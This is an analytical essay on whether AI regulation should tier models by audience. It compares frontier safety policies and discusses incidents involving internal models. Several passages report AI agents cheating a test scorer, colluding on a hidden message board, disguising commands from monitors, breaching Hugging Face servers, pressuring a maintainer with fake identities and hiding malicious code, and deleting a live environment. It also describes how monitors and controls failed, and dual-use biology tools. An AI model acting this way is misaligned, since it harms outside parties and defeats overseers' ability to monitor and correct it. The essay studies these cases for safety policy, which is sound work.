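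OpenAI's rule for self-improvement is harder to understand. A model reaches High in this category when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That describes in-house use, yet the only specific requirement at that level is better security. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" when a model with High capabilities can also carry out long tasks without human direction.

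Audience also affects which models OpenAI tests. Its examples of deployments that need testing include every frontier model it plans to release, but only those in-house agents that substantially advance the frontier. An in-house agent slightly better than the last one might therefore go untested until release, even though several small improvements can add up to a large one.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It addresses smaller harms than the first, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But it covers in-house models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. If an employee used an unreleased model to plan a poisoning that could kill 200 people, neither framework would clearly apply. The death toll would be too low for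 the first, and the second covers this kind of misuse only for released models. OpenAI may have other measures against such misuse.

The governance framework handles uncertainty better than Canada's questionnaire, which gives an unknown answer the fewest points. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule that out.

### Astra and the duty to halt

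If a model reaches Critical, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The rule was first tested in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security rules, while much of it waited for those rules to be in place.

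Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. The framework update had still been only a plan on 18 August.

The threshold therefore slowed development before the public had access, which no rule based on audience would have done. But OpenAI also wrote the standard that allowed work to resume, and it had a commercial interest in resuming. The Astra case supports both judgments in an April 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The critique welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

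OpenAI has since proposed a stricter approach to training. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

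### Stricter isolation for a smaller audience

Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into another company's systems in July. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model.

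OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases on for more thorough automated investigation. These checks add roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

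In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's approach from training to release. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm on its own. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of barriers. Staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

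During internal deployment, employees use the model for ordinary work outside that isolation, and the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, so it first tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in the public version. This goes further than the 2025 framework, which required such misuse safeguards only for external deployment.

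External deployment adds many users, some of them malicious. OpenAI then runs more safety tests, publishes a system card with the results and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also investigates suspicious accounts.

Isolation is thus strictest when the audience is smallest. 日本時事新聞 gives OpenAI's three reasons, none of which a count of human users would reflect: research models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than the public can, and training involves vast numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. In one research project, OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to work on a famous fluid-flow problem.

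A later incident shows how the new controls work in practice. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a fault in a network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. The 35-second limit would not prevent such a delay, because it starts only when someone gives the order to stop. After the incident, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two further barriers.

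Tests before internal deployment can also miss dangers that appear only when a model does real work on company systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited in-house use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, so the company paused access, designed new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This is a good argument for widening access gradually, even among employees.

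### Anthropic's reports on in-house models

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies heavily on publication. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, what safeguards they have and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Each report must cover every model that Anthropic has released, but it must cover an in-house model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than models in an earlier report. Only two kinds of risk count. One is high-stakes misalignment, where a widely trusted model with access to sensitive systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The other is automated research, where AI makes science progress faster than society can adapt. At a minimum, the report includes any in-house model that does large-scale, fully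 autonomous research.

The last of these triggers is the easiest to check, because a company should know whether it has handed a research programme to a model. The trigger depends on how the model is used, regardless of how many employees are involved.

A greater risk of biological weapons is not enough on its own to bring an in-house model into the report. That makes sense if the danger comes from customers, who cannot reach the model, but less so if it comes from an employee or a thief. Anthropic does address insiders in its recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks developers should probably restrict what staff, including the chief executive, can do with internal models once AI can automate research.

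The deadline for a risk analysis also depends on the model's audience. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a significantly more capable model. For an in-house model that goes well beyond those already analysed, it has 30 days from the date it determines that the model does so. If staff start using a model on 1 March and the company reaches that conclusion on 20 March, the analysis is due by 19 April, after 49 days of use. The policy sets no deadline for reaching the conclusion. Proposals for a waiting period before internal use would narrow this gap.

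This order is awkward because Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage to be greatest in systems that major AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a system could influence how its successors are trained and distort the evidence about their safety. Outsiders might still learn from a report published a month later, but it could not prevent sabotage that had already happened.

The threshold for automated research also requires a difficult judgement. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The alternative test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Only people with access to a company's internal data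 can easily tell how much of such a jump its own models caused.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but warned that such findings were becoming harder to make with confidence and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Because of this, it still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. This acts as a safety buffer because the extra scrutiny did not depend on a disputed test result.

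### Which duties are firm?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability thresholds. Its September 2025 version requires a safety case review before the external launch of any model that reaches a relevant critical capability level. Large-scale internal deployment requires such a review only if the model reaches the levels for automating or accelerating AI research.

The main triggers in the OpenAI and Anthropic policies are as follows.

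| Company and stage | Trigger | Duty | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training | High capability | Security controls | OpenAI judges the capability |
| OpenAI, training | Critical capability | Safeguards during development, and a halt until a standard for them exists | OpenAI writes the standard |
| OpenAI, internal deployment | High cyber capability and large-scale use | Safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI decides whether they are sufficient |
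| OpenAI, external deployment | High capability | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | OpenAI may relax them if a rival lacks comparable ones |
| Anthropic, training | Automated-research threshold | Logs of all critical development work, analysed by AI | A plan, with public reports on progress |
| Anthropic, internal deployment | Misalignment or automated-research risk well above that of models already analysed | Published analysis within 30 days of that finding | No deadline for the finding |
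| Anthropic, external deployment | Significantly more capable than models already analysed | Published analysis on release | Anthropic judges the difference |

These duties are all less binding than legal requirements. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

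Anthropic's policy used to be firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the typical elements of such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

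Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument about the total risk from AI, but it is less persuasive for protections that barely slow a company down, such as logging what its own agents do, which Anthropic includes in its own plans.

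Outside review could make discretionary judgements more credible, but Anthropic requires it only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer normally have the final say, although at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and staff can report violations anonymously.

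In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would independently assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring, and would have a secure place to work on site. This makes outside scrutiny less dependent on release, but OpenAI can choose whether to continue the arrangement.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

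These policies matter more if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. In an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They describe unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely, and some want the companies to stop training new ones.

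Unnamed sources cannot show how common these fears are, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. But published results support the claim that in-house models are ahead. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. A lead in mathematics does not necessarily mean an equal lead in hacking or deception, though Mills' sources also report that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead monitors about it.

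OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson answered more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company is responsible for its models from training onward, including when it uses them itself, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

One option under discussion is for companies to keep their most capable models in-house permanently and sell outsiders only products built with them. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the duties tied to release would never apply. OpenAI might never publish a system card for such a model. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of it only if the company concluded that the model's misalignment or automated-research risks were significantly greater than before. A scheme based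 on audience would place such a model in the lowest tier even if its developer considered it too dangerous to release.

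## Can an unreleased model be riskier than a released one?

In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release led an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model, and the company was still testing it when the attack took place. An unreleased model can therefore be more dangerous than most public ones, but how a tiering scheme should respond depends on why. If being unreleased itself makes a model more dangerous, regulators should reverse the usual ranking and apply stricter rules to unreleased models than to public ones. If the danger comes from something that often goes with being unreleased, such as missing safeguards, they should use that factor to decide which models face stricter rules.

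### Why in-house use might be more dangerous

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a model just before release is too late. By then, a thief could have stolen the model, an employee could have misused it, or the model could have pursued aims nobody gave it. METR wanted companies to test earlier, monitor and secure their internal models better, and be more open about what they had built.

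One reason for concern is that internal models often run with fewer safeguards, sometimes deliberately. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer has to switch off the filters that would stop it from trying. Customers normally get a version with the filters on.

Internal models may also have wider permissions. A customer's agent usually works on the customer's own files, while a developer's agent may be able to read the company's source code or start a training run. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) says that external deployment is more visible and gets more outside scrutiny, but that companies can use internal systems for high-stakes work, such as automating research, speeding up critical business processes and handling sensitive data. Internal systems also keep changing, so an assessment may soon be out of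 date.

A third reason is that companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it does so no more often.

The fourth is influence on later models, which is central to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) by Stix and colleagues. The paper describes a company that uses a model to help develop the next one. If the first model has aims its makers did not intend, it could weaken safety research or pass its flaws on to its successor, which then helps build another model. Each generation may be harder to check than the last, and automation leaves people less time to check it. In a second scenario, the models work as intended, but automated research gives one company enormous power before anyone outside notices.

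An ordinary mistake can spread in the same way. Suppose an in-house model makes 1,000 changes a day to the software that trains its successor, and one change in 10,000 weakens a safety measure without anyone noticing. After a year there would be about 36 such flaws. If the company then releases the successor to a billion people, they will all use a product affected by an in-house model that perhaps a few hundred employees ever saw.

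Finally, in-house models get less outside scrutiny. Customers, journalists and independent researchers start finding faults in a public model the day it is released, but they can't test an in-house model without access.

### The case for keeping a model in-house

There are good reasons to think internal use is safer. A company can check its employees' backgrounds and restrict a powerful model to the few who need it. A few dozen vetted researchers would be very unlikely to produce anything like Grok's millions of sexualised images.

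A developer can also log everything an internal model does, including its written reasoning, without the privacy concerns that customers' conversations raise. It can withdraw the model quickly too, because doing so mostly delays research. Withdrawing a public model disrupts every business that depends on it, and a developer can't get back copies that people have downloaded.

The first argument is about people misusing a model, so it has little force when the model acts without anyone's instructions. The other two depend on speed, because logs prevent harm only if someone reads them in time, and a company can withdraw a model only after it notices a problem.

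### What happened to Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. Each agent receives software with a known weakness and has to exploit it to get a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had forbidden internet access and intended the agents to work separately.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the incident was an internal-only research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. OpenAI's technical report adds that it had trained this model for persistence, collaboration between agents, and other abilities.

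The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents based on several models. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

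Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials for the company's internal systems, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents targeted other systems besides Hugging Face. One took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, without compromising Modal itself. Agents also misused an account at another outside service and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

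The agents were trying to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their flags, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. Most agents already had the correct flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents that found the board refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

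A count of users would have been almost useless as a warning, because only a few employees worked with the research model. The number of agents running at once and the computing power each could use would have been much more informative.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company gives the dates in its technical report.

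| Date | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who responded to the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
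| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping ExploitGym, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

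The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came about eight weeks after the first sighting. The activity had been recorded, as the case for in-house use assumes, and investigators later used the company's logs to reconstruct much of it. But the people who saw the early signs knew only part of what was happening, and those with authority to act did not understand what the signs meant.

Withdrawing the model also took longer than one might expect. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it halted training and use of models derived from the main one. But it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A public model with millions of customers would probably have been harder to switch off, but even a shutdown within minutes of the alert would have come six days too late for Hugging Face.

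OpenAI isolated the model's weights (the files that contain what it has learned) in restricted storage. Besides pausing training and tightening monitoring that summer, OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents. These measures directly address the causes of the attack, but a future incident may have different causes.

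### How much the missing safeguards mattered

The attack most strongly supports the concern about reduced safeguards. OpenAI's public products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests, instructions for the model to stay within its task, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. None of these safeguards applied to the ExploitGym runs, and OpenAI was not monitoring the models' written reasoning during them either.

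After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. At that ratio, 10,000 agents without these protections would cause about as many break-ins as 1 million agents with them, given the same tasks. Few customers give an agent an impossible hacking task, so the real gap between the public product and the internal test may have been even larger.

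OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

These are OpenAI's own estimates, and it calls some of the experiments preliminary. It also improved its monitors using what it had learned from the attack, so they may be better at catching this attack than the next one. But even if the true reduction were only tenfold rather than a hundredfold, safeguards would still matter a great deal.

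GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to the public, but it was not safe in tests where OpenAI had removed its filters and reduced other safeguards. One Sol agent repeated an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server. Another copied part of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows of test data.

The internal model still did much more of the damage. That could be because of its training, but it may also have run more often or with more computing power than Sol. OpenAI has not published a rate for each model under equal conditions, so we can't tell from the attack how much riskier the internal model was.

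### What the attack says about the other explanations

The danger came from what the agents could reach in practice, including shared internal services. Wide permissions, in the usual sense, explain little of what happened. A checklist of the agents' permissions would have looked reassuring, because OpenAI had not given them internet access or a channel to one another, and had not authorised them to interact with Hugging Face.

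To find the limits of its models, OpenAI also gave some agents far more computing power than a customer would have, letting them reason at much greater length than its public products allow. The more an agent could reason, the more likely it was to join the message board. A list of permissions does not include this extra computing power, although a developer could easily report it.

The evidence on capability is mixed. The agents needed great skill to find previously unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems, and a weaker model would probably have failed. But the internal model was similar in scale to one already on sale, so the agents do not seem to have needed a large lead over public models. Training for persistence and collaboration may have mattered more.

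The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, analysed its own hacking tests and found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. It concludes that the details of a model's training, including alignment training, strongly affect how often the model cheats. Capability affects how much harm a cheating model can do.

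The attack offers only a hint that a model could influence later ones. Agents were sometimes rewarded for cheating during training, and they probed the systems around them more often as training went on. A model's behaviour carried over from its own training into a later test, which is a much smaller step than passing an aim on to a successor. On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model found files that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access, but this was possible only because the files were still there.

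The agents also interfered with the evidence about themselves. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors finally saw. If the agents had fooled the scorer, they would have seemed better at hacking than they were, which would more likely have led to extra safeguards than to missing ones. Developers should worry more about a model that can edit its record to hide dangerous behaviour. These agents were trying to get a higher score, and neither investigation suggests they were trying to shape future models.

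The lack of outside scrutiny mattered more. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. If Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in, the public might have learned of the attack later or not at all.

Even the outside investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The investigators spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, far more access than outsiders usually get. But OpenAI defined the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its care not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editorial decisions.

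METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would need much more access. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Outsiders can run a public model in a limited way without anyone's permission, but they need the developer's agreement to do any of these things with an internal model.

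### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

A few days after OpenAI shut down its test, something similar happened at UK AISI. The institute's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers into approving it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

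Mythos 5 also sent harmful files and messages to real people. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

| | Attack on Hugging Face | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The developer | A government institute |
| Main model | Internal-only | Available to invited organisations |
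| Filters against hacking | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Extent | About 700 agents | 10 of 122 runs |
| Time before the tester's decisive alert | 8 days after the first break-in | Up to 3 days |
| Known harm | Break-in on 41 servers, some private data exposed | None found |

Both cases involved difficult or impossible tasks, persistent models and missing filters. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed.

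Permissions mattered more in the British case. UK AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and Mythos 5 never broke out of the test environment. The institute had accepted the risk of such access with earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as capabilities improved. It now wants staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

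This incident supports the case for controlled settings better than the one at OpenAI does. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They could do so because the whole test ran on the institute's own machines and no customers depended on it. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

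Mythos 5 also falls between "released" and "unreleased". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that Anthropic offered it only by invitation, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5, a related model that anyone can use, has safety filters that Mythos 5 lacks. The smaller audience is therefore part of the reason for the weaker safeguards, because Anthropic relies on choosing its customers carefully instead of filtering their requests. Vetting customers gives less protection against a model that exceeds a trustworthy customer's instructions.

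### Different models under similar conditions

AISI's figures allow a rough comparison between models, because all of them faced the same kind of challenge.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between 21% and 3% suggests that conditions alone don't explain the behaviour, but it may overstate the real gap. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so the nine runs were not fully independent.

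A follow-up by AISI researchers, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that the problem is wider than one model. The researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Both problems were especially strong in Mythos 5, but similar results appeared in models from other companies.

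The best evidence that being unreleased does not in itself make a model dangerous comes from four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. In each, a Claude model attacked real systems during a hacking test. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Anthropic has studied three of the four incidents in depth.

In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic offers both models to customers.

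The third model was an unreleased internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It broke into outside accounts but stopped as soon as it identified its target as real. In that run it behaved better than the two production models. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been chance.

Safeguards again made more difference than release did. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three attacks. Its monitoring results were less encouraging than OpenAI's. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Companies that reduce filters for research and rely on such monitors instead are therefore exposed to models that reason badly but persuasively. Other new monitors, which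 can block an action as it happens, caught these behaviours reliably in Anthropic's tests.

The search for these incidents also shows the limits of logging. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. That scan missed a set of transcripts that the company found only in August, while preparing files for METR. Those transcripts included the fourth attack, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January, so the record had been in the company's files for about seven months.

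## Do research tools and internal software agents carry risks that tiers miss?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused harm directly, but a research tool or an internal software agent can also cause harm through something it helps to make or run, such as a molecule, a cloud service or another model. Software agents have already played some part in real losses in this way, while the evidence on biological tools and AI-generated training data comes mainly from laboratory results.

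### A drug-design model with its goal reversed

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes a well-known example of dual use in AI, where the same research can serve good or harmful ends. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had a model that proposed new medicines and penalised any it predicted would be toxic. For a conference exercise, they made it favour predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be even more poisonous.

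*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model and how many candidates the search then produces. Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so the experiment did not show that any of them was toxic.

The model had the same few users before and after the change. Its documented purpose, finding medicines, would also have stayed the same, so a tier based on intended purpose would have missed the change, just as a user count would.

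### How many biological tools cause concern?

In 2025, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a *Global Risk Index* of AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate. The researchers found more than 1,000 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. The results appear in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a follow-up project.

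| Rating | Tools | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | High concern |
| Amber | 15 | Needs a case-by-case assessment |
| Neither | 29 | Less concern |

According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, the index considers how far a tool's abilities would help someone misuse it, how mature the tool is and how easy it is to obtain. The index does not name the tools it rated, which is prudent but prevents outsiders from checking the ratings. A Red rating is an expert judgement about what a tool could do, and does not mean that anyone has misused it.

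According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, eight of the 13 Red tools are fully open source. Anyone may download these eight, so a trigger that defines audience by public access could cover them. But a threshold of 100,000 or a million users would probably miss all 13, because few people have a reason to use specialised biology software.

Putting every advanced biological tool in a high tier would produce many false alarms, since about half of the 57 received neither a Red nor an Amber rating. These false alarms could do considerable harm. Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools could speed up the development of drugs and vaccines by providing insights that once took years of experiments.

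### The DNA-screening study and the repair

Companies that make DNA to order check orders against known dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers tested whether AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that these checks no longer recognised it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that thousands of redesigned sequences got through.

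heise online's *Study* describes how the researchers used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and tried them on four commercial screening systems. They then worked with the industry to update the software. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, so about 3% would still pass.

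The variants existed only as computer predictions, and nobody knows how the proteins would work in practice. The study therefore showed a gap in screening without showing that the variants could serve as weapons.

The repair also left the design tools unchanged. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an account of the same project, calls DNA synthesis a key choke point because it turns digital designs into physical instructions. A regulator that looks only at the AI tool would overlook the screening of synthesis orders and might overestimate the danger.

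### How much do physical obstacles help?

Sceptics point out that a design alone harms nobody, because someone would still have to obtain the materials, produce the agent, keep it stable and deliver it. Much of that takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to make biological weapons failed. There seems to be no documented case of anyone being hurt by something designed with one of these AI tools.

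AI may weaken some of these obstacles. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that general-purpose models can already guide motivated users. An agent might also operate a specialised tool for someone who couldn't use it alone, which would enlarge the tool's real audience without adding registered users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, examines preliminary risks from this combination in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026).

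Screening works only at companies that use it, and mainly against known threats. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert called it a significant challenge to predict which future synthetic proteins would be dangerous.

The physical obstacles are a good reason to doubt that a design tool alone would let a novice make a weapon. They are less reassuring about a laboratory with harmful aims that already has the skills and equipment and might lack only the design. How much a tool would help such a group is still conjecture, because an experiment to settle the question would itself be dangerous.

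Some proposals would control the tools directly. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues for reviewing risks and benefits before a model exists. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends managed access, in which developers assign each tool a risk level and check that users have a legitimate reason for wanting it. If managed access worked, the most dangerous tools would have the fewest users, so a scheme that counted users would rank the tools in roughly the wrong order.

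### Amazon's outages

An internal software agent can harm customers more directly than a design tool can, because it can change systems they already depend on. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. In one of them, in December 2025, engineers let a coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. This caused a 13-hour disruption to a service that customers use to track their spending.

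Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one region, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. The company denied that the other incident had affected AWS. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

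In March, the Financial Times reported on an internal meeting about a series of outages in Amazon's online shop. A briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. It said that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal page.

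Amazon's distinction between user error and AI error matters more for blame than for tiering. A tier should reflect the expected harm from a system as people actually set it up, and engineers sometimes grant too many permissions. The reply about the online shop also describes an enabling use that would be easy to miss, in which the tool changed nothing itself but its advice contributed to an outage.

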